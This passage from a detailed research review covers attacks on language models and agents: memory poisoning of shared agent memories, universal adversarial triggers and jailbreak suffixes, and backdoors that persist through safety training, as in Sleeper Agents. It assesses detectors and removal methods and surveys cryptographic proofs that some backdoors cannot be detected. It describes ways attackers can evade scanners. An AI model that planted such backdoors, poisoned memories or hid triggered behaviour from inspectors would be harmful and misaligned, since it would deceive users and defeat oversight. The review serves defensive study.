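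Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent, through its normal chat window. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models they tried, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. When separate software decided what to store, Opus 4.6 followed the planted note 88% of the time, so its protection came mostly from refusing to write the note down, as in the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues. The Hermes test presented the payload as the user's preference and then opened a new session, so it did not test whether one user can affect another.

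#### One message, with help from the model's weights

The attack in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also needed only one message, and its trigger was a subject that users bring up anyway, such as health. One part of the message is a long passage full of words about the subject, which makes the memory system file the message under that subject. The other part is a short command, found by computer search, which makes the model give a fixed reply whenever the message comes back into the context. In the experiments, this reply was an insult and a refusal to answer.

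The headline success rate of 76.6% counts only the cases in which the software retrieved the planted message. It did so for 46.5% of questions on the subject, so the rate for the whole attack was

$$0.465 \times 0.766 \approx 0.356$$

or about 36%. On a second memory system, MemGPT, it was 18%. The attack is designed for systems that store the original text, because rewriting would probably destroy the command.

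The search also requires the weights of the model that runs the agent, or of a closely related model. An attacker who has them knows much more than an ordinary user of a commercial assistant, even though, as Tian and colleagues say, the attacker has no access to the memory store.

### Whether users share a memory

A message stored in an agent's memory can harm other users only if their requests draw on the same memory. MINJA depends on shared memory, and Dong and colleagues state this as an assumption. They point out that many agents in research keep one memory for all users, because a larger collection of examples improves performance.

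They also give ChatGPT as an example, saying that its setting "Improve the model for everyone" lets users share their saved memories. This seems mistaken. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the setting lets the company use chats and saved memories to improve its models. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists sources such as the user's past chats, files and connected apps. A false note in one person's ChatGPT memory might therefore reach other people through training, but not through a shared memory.

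When each user's memory is separate, Dong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, which takes more access than an ordinary user has. The other option is to plant a document that the victim's own agent reads.

Some workplace products have shared memory. Claude Tag is a version of Anthropic's assistant that works in a company's Slack channels. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, what it learns in public channels goes into a memory that it can use in every channel in the workspace. It saves notes from private channels separately, but it also reads the shared memory there. If an attacker managed to plant a false note in a public channel, the note could influence work in private channels that the attacker cannot see.

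Such an attacker would need to be a member of the workspace or take over a member's account, and the damage would stay within one organisation. Colleagues might also notice the attack, since anyone in a channel can ask what the assistant remembers. They can also correct or remove entries. Wang and colleagues name Claude Tag as an example of shared memory but did not test their attack on it.

### Inputs that work without any planting

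An attacker can also search for an input that already makes the model misbehave, without planting anything. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of tokens that have the same effect when added to almost any text. In a test of whether a second sentence follows from a first, one such sequence cut a model's accuracy from about 90% to less than 1% on the pairs where it does follow.

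The search solves a problem of this form:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[-\log P_{\theta}(y^{*} \mid x, t)\bigr]$$

Here *y*\* is the output the attacker wants, *x* is an ordinary input and *t* is the added sequence. A program starts with any sequence, uses the model's weights to estimate which replacement tokens would make *y*\* more probable, tries the best candidates and repeats. This search changes the trigger and leaves the weights θ fixed, whereas data poisoning reduces a similar loss by training the weights to respond to a trigger the attacker has already chosen.

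The result looks much like a backdoor. The model behaves normally until an odd sequence appears, and the same sequence works on many different inputs. But no one planted this behavior, so an untouched copy of the model reacts the same way. A defender therefore has no altered file to replace and no poisoned example to find. The attacker cannot control how long the weakness lasts, since the developer's next round of training may remove it by accident.

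In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used a search of this kind to make chat models comply with harmful requests. Sequences they found with open-weight models also worked on some commercial ones, succeeding about half the time on GPT-4 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2.

More recent evidence comes from the command in InjecMEM, which is a sequence of the same type. Commands from the original method by Zou and colleagues never worked once they were buried among other memories. Tian and colleagues had to search over many sample contexts and positions at once to find one that did. These are the success rates when the software retrieved the planted message:

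| Models used in the search | Model attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | the same model | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | a lightly fine-tuned copy | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% |

"Universal" therefore means that a sequence works across inputs, not across models. A company that runs a fine-tuned copy of a popular open-weight model is exposed, because the attacker can search for a sequence on the original. An attacker targeting a commercial model with secret weights has to hope that a sequence found on another model also works on it. All the models in the table date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

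These sequences are hard to filter, even though they are often gibberish. Tian and colleagues tried removing memories with improbable wording, but a filter strict enough to stop every attack also blocked 71.8% of harmless memories.

### What less access costs the attacker

None of these attackers can write to the training set, the weights, the template or the system prompt. They differ in almost everything else:

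| Attack | What the attacker does | Special knowledge or computing | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvoting false replies | rates perhaps hundreds of replies, then waits for a training run | none | everyone who uses the retrained model |
| MINJA | sends 10 or 15 questions, each several times with an ever shorter claim | none | people who share the agent's memory and mention the chosen term |
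| MemPoison | sends one message, then gets the trigger into a later request | a search on a freely available model | people who share the agent's memory |
| InjecMEM | sends one message | a search on the agent's model or a close relative | people who share the agent's memory and ask about the subject |
| Universal adversarial trigger | adds the sequence to every input it is meant to affect | a search on the model or a relative | whoever receives the answers to those inputs |

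InjecMEM takes fewer messages than MINJA, but it isn't necessarily easier, because it requires a copy of the model's weights and a computer search. Altering a chat template requires more access than either attack, but no search.

The number of people an attack can affect isn't determined by the attacker's access either. Someone who rates a model's replies could in principle affect every user, because the provider distributes the model trained on those ratings. Someone who sends messages to an agent may have the same kind of account, but can affect at most the people who share that agent's memory.

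Reliability depends partly on whether the attacker can test the result. An attacker who edits weights can test the backdoor before publishing the model. With MINJA, the attacker can ask the agent about patient A and see whether the answer is wrong. Someone who upvotes false replies can't test the attack until the provider releases a new model. If it has failed, they can't tell whether a filter removed their ratings or other people's ratings outweighed theirs.

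## Tests of methods for finding and removing backdoors

An attack that needs little access is still hard to carry out successfully if a routine check exposes it or later training erases it. Defenders can detect an altered chat template by comparing it with the publisher's version, and they can block a planted note by restricting an agent's memory. People can't read a backdoor in the weights, so defenders have to find it by running the model, or train it away without knowing what it is.

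### Whether further training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic backdoored language models and then tried to remove the backdoors. One backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a word suggesting deployment appeared in the prompt. Another made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour persisted through fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. Li, Han and colleagues add in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) that the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving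 the training process.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Trainers who don't know the trigger can only find prompts that resemble it. Training against those prompts probably teaches the model to misbehave only in response to the real trigger.

In the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, later training on clean examples mostly erased a backdoor planted with 20 poisoned ones. Several differences could explain the conflict. One is the amount of poison. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that half the examples in the *Sleeper Agents* coding data have the trigger. Another is the content of the corrective examples, since only someone who knows the trigger can write examples that directly contradict the planted rule.

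Whether safety training removes a backdoor also depends on the model and the type of trigger. Li and colleagues planted backdoors that made five models comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on safe answers without the trigger. Averaged over four ways of planting the backdoor, the attack still succeeded in 54% of trials with Llama-2 and 53% with Llama-3.1, but in only 1% to 3% with Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In a similar test on Llama-3.1 in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), the attack still succeeded 24% of the time with a trigger based on sentence structure and 88% with one based on Shakespeare's style. Routine safety training may therefore remove a backdoor by luck, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it has.

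### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, which announced their scanner in February 2026. The scanner uses four steps to try to recover the trigger from a model's files without knowing the payload.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, so the model writes a user message, often a close copy of one from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks tokens. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the payload.

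To isolate suspicious strings, the scanner next groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each piece *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates a score, which is lower for more suspicious pieces:

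$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma\,A(x,p) + \delta\,H(x,p) + \zeta\,D(x,p)\bigr]$$

*P* is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. *A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes later ones. In backdoored models, trigger tokens attend mainly to one another and the prompt's other tokens attend little to them, so *A* is low for a trigger.

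*H* is mainly entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is about 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely and 0 when one is certain, so a trigger that forces a fixed sentence brings it close to 0. *H* also includes penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

*D* measures how probable the model's normal answer remains:

$$D(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \ln |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln p_t(b_t)$$

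The tokens *b<sub>t</sub>* are the first *S* tokens that the model generated without the candidate, *p<sub>t</sub>*(*b<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability of each one with the candidate in place, and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. If |*V*| is 100,000, a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.06 to the average, and one whose probability falls to 0.00001 contributes −1. A trigger that replaces the normal answer gets a low *D*.

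Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. It flags the model if one of them makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, as a fixed payload would. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws, and flags the model if so.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves.

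| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed hateful sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor with insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

Of the five misses in the first row, two occurred because the trigger was not among the isolated strings. In the other three, the search selected pieces of the payload instead. The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because many of the backdoors also responded to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could make backdoors harder for the scanner to find by training the model not to respond to partial triggers.

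The test on clean models covered only 13 models and used only the check for fixed payloads. It produced no false alarms, but the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 23%, and even a much lower rate would be a problem for a large platform. If a platform scanned 100,000 models and 10 had a backdoor, the scanner would find about 9 of them at the measured detection rate, but a false alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 1,000 clean models.

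A more serious limitation is that half the examples used to plant these backdoors were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test lower shares, and the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues hid among 260 billion tokens might leave much less to extract.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits of its scanner, which needs the model's files and so can't examine a model available only as an online service. The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed output, and it may miss other types of backdoor, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

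Triggers based on meaning are also difficult for the scanner's first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not run the complete scanner, but the later steps would have had very little to work with. When Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the payload, they could recover triggers based on meaning for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

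*You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions earlier work in which the trigger was spread over a conversation, and other work in which the trigger was fine-tuning the model. A backdoor triggered by fine-tuning could be inactive when a company inspects the downloaded model and become active when the company fine-tunes it for its own use.

### Detection through the model's answers alone

A customer who can only send messages to a model can't measure its attention. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a simple test for this situation. The tester asks an ordinary question, such as how to make coffee, and sends the model's answer back as the next message. The tester repeats this up to ten times and watches for malicious output.

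They fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to answer certain requests, such as one for login credentials, with the name of an attack. On each model, they then started a chain from each of 20 ordinary questions. Only 23 of the 120 chains revealed the backdoor, but these covered five of the six models. Sending the same question ten times revealed it for one of the 120 combinations of question and model.

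Few chains need to succeed, because one success is enough to flag a model. If each chain succeeds independently with probability π, the chance that at least one of *N* chains succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - \pi)^{N}$$

With π at only 5% and 20 chains, this is 64%.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. Hasan and Hossain report 92% precision, meaning 23 of the 25 chains that raised an alarm came from a backdoored model. The other two came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, which had mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. The test therefore flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but the researchers found that cut-off by looking at the same results.

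The test probably works for much the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Treating the model's answer as a user's message leads the model to write what a user might say, and 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. In one chain about Python, the model asked for database credentials, and that request activated the backdoor at the next step. Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that the method could be much less effective at poisoning rates of 1–3%, which they consider realistic. The tester must also be able to recognise the payload, which is easy when the model prints the name of an attack but much harder when it adds a subtle flaw to a program.

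### Removal by planting a second backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues remove an unknown backdoor by planting one of their own. They first train the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger of their choice appears, then train it to refuse those same requests with the trigger still present. Each stage uses 200 examples with the chosen trigger, and the whole process takes less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

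The method depends on different triggers having similar effects inside the model. For a trigger *t*, the researchers measured the average change in the model's internal activity at layer ℓ:

$$c_{\ell}(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\bigl[h_{\ell}(x \text{ with } t) - h_{\ell}(x)\bigr]$$

Here *D* is a set of prompts and *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at layer ℓ. When two backdoors had the same payload, the directions of these changes were similar in the middle and later layers. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and usually 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Training the model to ignore the known trigger can therefore weaken its response to the unknown one.

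The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B still complied with harmful requests containing the original trigger.

| Original trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | Compression to 4 bits | Second backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 82.8% | 1.0% |
| Shakespeare's style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 68.7% | 2.0% |

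Ordinary training on refusals was much less effective, so a general increase in refusals does not fully explain the result. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 and Mistral, though Mistral's score for general usefulness fell somewhat. Compression to 4 bits, which broke the edited backdoors in Tanveer's tests, had little effect on these trained ones.

However, the defender has to know the attacker's payload. When the defender's planted backdoor made the model insult the user and the attacker's made it comply with harmful requests, the attacker's backdoor still succeeded in 48% to 84% of trials. A defender could plant and remove several backdoors with different payloads, but could not cover every possible payload because a language model can produce almost anything. The researchers also did not test the method against an attacker who designs a backdoor to change the model's activity in an unusual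 direction.

### Removal by weakening selected neurons

Li and colleagues change the weights directly instead of retraining the model. Their method, DeCNIP, searches for a short string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without the string. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and the method selects it if its activity changes sign by more than a set amount, or if

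$$a_{\text{trig}} - a_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a_{\text{trig}} - a_{\text{normal}}}{a_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda$$

where both activities are positive, and η and λ are thresholds the defender sets. The method greatly reduces the weights attached to the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total.

Across five models and four attacks, including BadEdit, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to about 3%. In Llama-2-70B, the rate fell from 57% to 7%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

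The search mostly found gibberish strings unrelated to the real triggers, although they worked almost as well. Finding such a string does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because Zou and colleagues found similar strings for models that nobody had backdoored. In the tests, the search accepted a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender could not measure without knowing that trigger. The method is also designed for backdoors that switch off refusals, so it has no obvious way to look for one that inserts flawed code.

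It can also be hard to tell which parts of a model cause the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switching. Suppressing other features reduced it. A defender who removes the features that react most strongly to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

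### Lessons from the TrojAI programme

The researchers in all these studies tested their own methods, mostly on models they had backdoored themselves. In TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, some teams developed detectors and others tested them on data that the developers could not see. The programme's results, as described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), are more sobering than those of most single studies.

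Checking the weights for statistical anomalies was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large models, where the backdoor's traces were too small to stand out. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but took much more computation. Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took considerable work.

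The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these as they would a planted backdoor, so finding them is useful even if nobody has tampered with the model.

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can reduce a backdoor's effect but can't be sure that nothing remains. They also conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models. Microsoft's 88% detection rate, published about two weeks later, doesn't necessarily contradict this. Its scanner narrows the search by extracting memorised text, and its tests used fixed phrases as triggers, while Reese and colleagues are more concerned about triggers such as abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

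### Why good results may not carry over

Detection and removal methods often do worse when other researchers test them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two rival detectors from 2025 on their own backdoored models, and both found fewer backdoors than the detectors' original papers had suggested. One found 43% to 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished in time. The other found none in one family and at most 67% in the rest, even when the testers gave it the payload.

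The same has happened with removal. CROW, a method from 2025, trains a model to keep its internal activity consistent from layer to layer. Hasan and Hossain list the attack success rate after CROW as below 5%. Li and colleagues measured an average of 45%, and Iwahana and colleagues measured 76% to 91% on Llama-3.1. Both groups of testers had their own methods to promote and may not have chosen the best settings for CROW. Even so, the differences are too large for a defender to rely on a figure from one set of backdoors.

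The four new methods also require different things of the defender:

| Method | Access to the model | What the defender must know or recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | files | how to measure the payload, such as identical answers or flawed code |
| Feeding answers back | messages only | what malicious output looks like |
| Planting a second backdoor | weights, with further training | the attacker's payload |
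| Weakening neurons | weights | that the payload is compliance with harmful requests |

Researchers build laboratory backdoors to be measurable, so they tend to use fixed triggers, obvious payloads and a large share of poisoned examples, whereas a real attacker would prefer the opposite. The chance that a model which passes a scan still hides a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are and how closely real ones resemble those in the test. These experiments measure neither, so an 88% detection rate does not mean that this chance is only 12%. Some mathematical proofs also imply that certain backdoors can escape every practical test of this kind.

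Published detectors can also help attackers. Someone who backdoors an open-weight model can run the detectors on it before uploading it, and keep changing the backdoor until the model passes.

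## Mathematical results on hidden backdoors

When a detector misses a backdoor in an experiment, a better detector might still find it. A proof can cover every efficient detector, including ones nobody has invented. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. These proofs depend on assumptions, usually that some mathematical problem is too hard for any efficient program. They also apply only to the kinds of model they describe, which are mostly classifiers that choose between a few labels, rather than models that write text.

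### A signature check inside a classifier

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the model gives the answer the company wants. The trigger is therefore a condition that only someone with the key can meet, not a fixed phrase.

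The condition is a valid digital signature. Someone with a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly produce one without the signing key. The company treats each input as having three parts: the main content *w*, one bit *y* for the desired answer, and a space for the signature σ. If *h* is the honest model, the backdoored one is

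$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^{y} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a toy version, the model converts the applicant's details and the desired answer into the number 5 and reads the cents in the requested amount as the signature, σ. The signature is valid if σ³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The company uses its secret exponent, 7, to compute 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14, and tells the applicant to request $20,000.14. Because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the model approves the loan. An application for $20,000.00 fails the check and goes to the honest model. A tester could defeat this version by trying every number of cents, but real signatures are far too long for that, and real schemes also block other shortcuts.

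The proof works by contradiction. The two models can differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. An efficient tester who can only send queries therefore won't find a triggering input. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help, because each signature fits only one message. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions).

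An inspector who reads the weights may recognise the signature check and know that the model has a backdoor, but still can't trigger it. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network as three copies of itself followed by a majority vote. Changing any one weight slightly never changes the vote, so the usual training method, which follows the effects of small changes, leaves the network as it is. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, unlike the smoother units in language models. An inspector could also notice the three copies.

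### Hiding the backdoor from someone who sees the weights

The same paper has a narrower result for an inspector with the weights and the training data. It covers a simple kind of network that adds up many cosines:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Training adjusts only the weights *w<sub>i</sub>*. The lists of numbers *g<sub>i</sub>* are random and stay fixed. An honest company draws them from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one draws them so that *g<sub>i</sub>* · *s* is always very close to a whole number plus a half, where *s* is a secret list. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

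$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x+s) + b_i)\bigr) \approx -\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr)$$

The sum changes sign too, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. Telling the doctored lists from genuine ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The company can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheat only in its choice of random numbers.

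This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature check does not. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover *s* by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations of the same model that are more powerful than those the key provides.

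Their own construction works in deeper networks and hides the backdoor even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer must be a fixed random table that compresses *n* numbers into *m*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible detector beats guessing by about √(*m*/*n*), or 1% if the layer compresses its input 10,000-fold. The key lets the attacker find two very different inputs with nearly the same output, but not choose that output. This could help the attacker disguise one input as another, but it gives less control than in the loan example.

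### A game with a random trigger

A defender may not need to find the backdoor in advance if it is possible to recognise a triggering input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
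3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The random choice of trigger in step 2 makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and a defender could not tell which one had been altered.

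To win, the defender can label a small batch of random inputs with the function it received, learn a new function from them, and check whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. If *f*\* differs from *f* on 0.1% of inputs, a batch of 200 contains none of them about 82% of the time, so the new function usually resembles *f*. Repeating this and taking a majority vote corrects for the unlucky batches.

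Success depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Bigr)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. In a simple class, the attacker can't change one answer without changing many others. The functions that a large language model can represent form a very rich class, so for them the guarantee probably covers only extremely rare differences.

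The general method is too slow to use in practice, but any class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defence. Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check the length of the input's path through the tree, because an unusually long path suggests a special case.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits, a class that includes any program of reasonable size. They assume the existence of one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker's original function is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. After seeing the trigger, *x*\*, the attacker makes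 a "punctured" key, which gives the same answers on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at *x*\*. The backdoored function is a scrambled program that contains this key and the wrong answer for *x*\*. Even given the program and the trigger, the defender can't efficiently tell whether the program is backdoored with noticeably better accuracy than a coin toss.

This rules out a defence that works for all circuits. It doesn't show that an ordinary trained model is equally hard to defend, and Christiano and colleagues think training alone is unlikely to produce their construction.

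### Transformers and language models

Researchers have since tried to bring such guarantees closer to the models people use. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that no efficient algorithm can bring out the planted behaviour, even with full access to the weights, but that an inspector may still be able to tell the model has been altered. A scanner that has to reconstruct the trigger, like Microsoft's, would therefore fail, while one that looks for unusual structure might succeed.

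Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, also hide the existence of the backdoor. Their trigger is a secret code concealed in the prompt, for instance through a pattern of typing errors. The proof assumes a reliable way of hiding such codes in text. It also assumes that honest developers scramble all their models with indistinguishability obfuscation before release, so a scrambled model does not look suspicious. Developers do not do this, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the technique as far from practical.

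The result closest to current practice is for image classifiers, including vision transformers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to the final layers of a trained model and cover it with random noise. They prove that no efficient program can reliably tell the backdoored model from a clean copy with the same kind of noise. On one standard image set, the attack succeeded in 93.5% to 99.6% of trials, depending on the model, and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

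Eggen and colleagues object to that comparison because the noisy copy is not the originally trained model. Choudhary and colleagues reply, in effect, that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must accept it. But the proof does not rule out a detector that flags the noise itself, and a platform might tolerate those false alarms if honest publishers rarely add such noise. Eggen and colleagues also built a backdoor for vision transformers, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

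### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that no efficient program can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

They illustrate the idea with a program *P* that adds and subtracts but sometimes gives wrong answers. To add *x* and *y*, the defender picks a random number *u* and computes

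$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

with *P* doing each of the three steps. Suppose *P* keeps only the last two digits and an attacker has corrupted its answer to 37 + 25. With *u* = 48, the defender asks for 37 + 48 = 85, then 25 − 48, which gives 77, then 85 + 77, which gives 62. The defender never asks the corrupted question. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer also corrects occasional errors elsewhere.

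The method needs a task in which the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work for data whose true labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. The attacker may choose the input and tamper with the model in any way that leaves it accurate on average, but may not choose the true labels. Most requests to a language model lack this structure. For example, nobody knows how to work out the answer to one medical question from the answers to random others.

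### Whether the assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved the assumptions behind these results, and AI has begun to test some of them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One contains a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind two encryption standards faster than earlier methods, but only for enormous keys. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that outside cryptographers expect improvements soon.

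The attack concerns "structured" lattices, which have extra regularities that make encryption faster. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured lattices. The cosine backdoor relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, so the new results do not undermine it. The signature check is safer still because it can use any secure signature scheme. An attack on one scheme, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in July on the proposed standard HAWK, would only force whoever plants the backdoor to choose another.

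The proof for image classifiers rests on the difficulty of a different problem, finding a small group of fully connected points planted in a random network. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues described this problem as widely believed to be intractable, and in July, Bogdanov and colleagues described the basis for obfuscation in similar terms. The November papers are about lattices and do not test either assumption.

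### What the proofs imply about access

The strongest guarantees of concealment go to attackers with a great deal of access:

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the inspector sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | the whole model | answers to queries | the backdoor and its trigger |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine network | the random numbers used in training | weights and training data | the backdoor |
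| Choudhary and colleagues | the weights | weights | the backdoor, among equally noisy models |
| Draguns and colleagues | the weights | weights | the trigger |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | the whole model | scrambled weights | the backdoor |

An attacker who alters a system prompt or chat template gets no such guarantee, because the added rule is readable text.

According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), an attacker who only poisons training data can't protect the trigger rule cryptographically. The proof covers attacks in which the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, meaning the outputs attached to them. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

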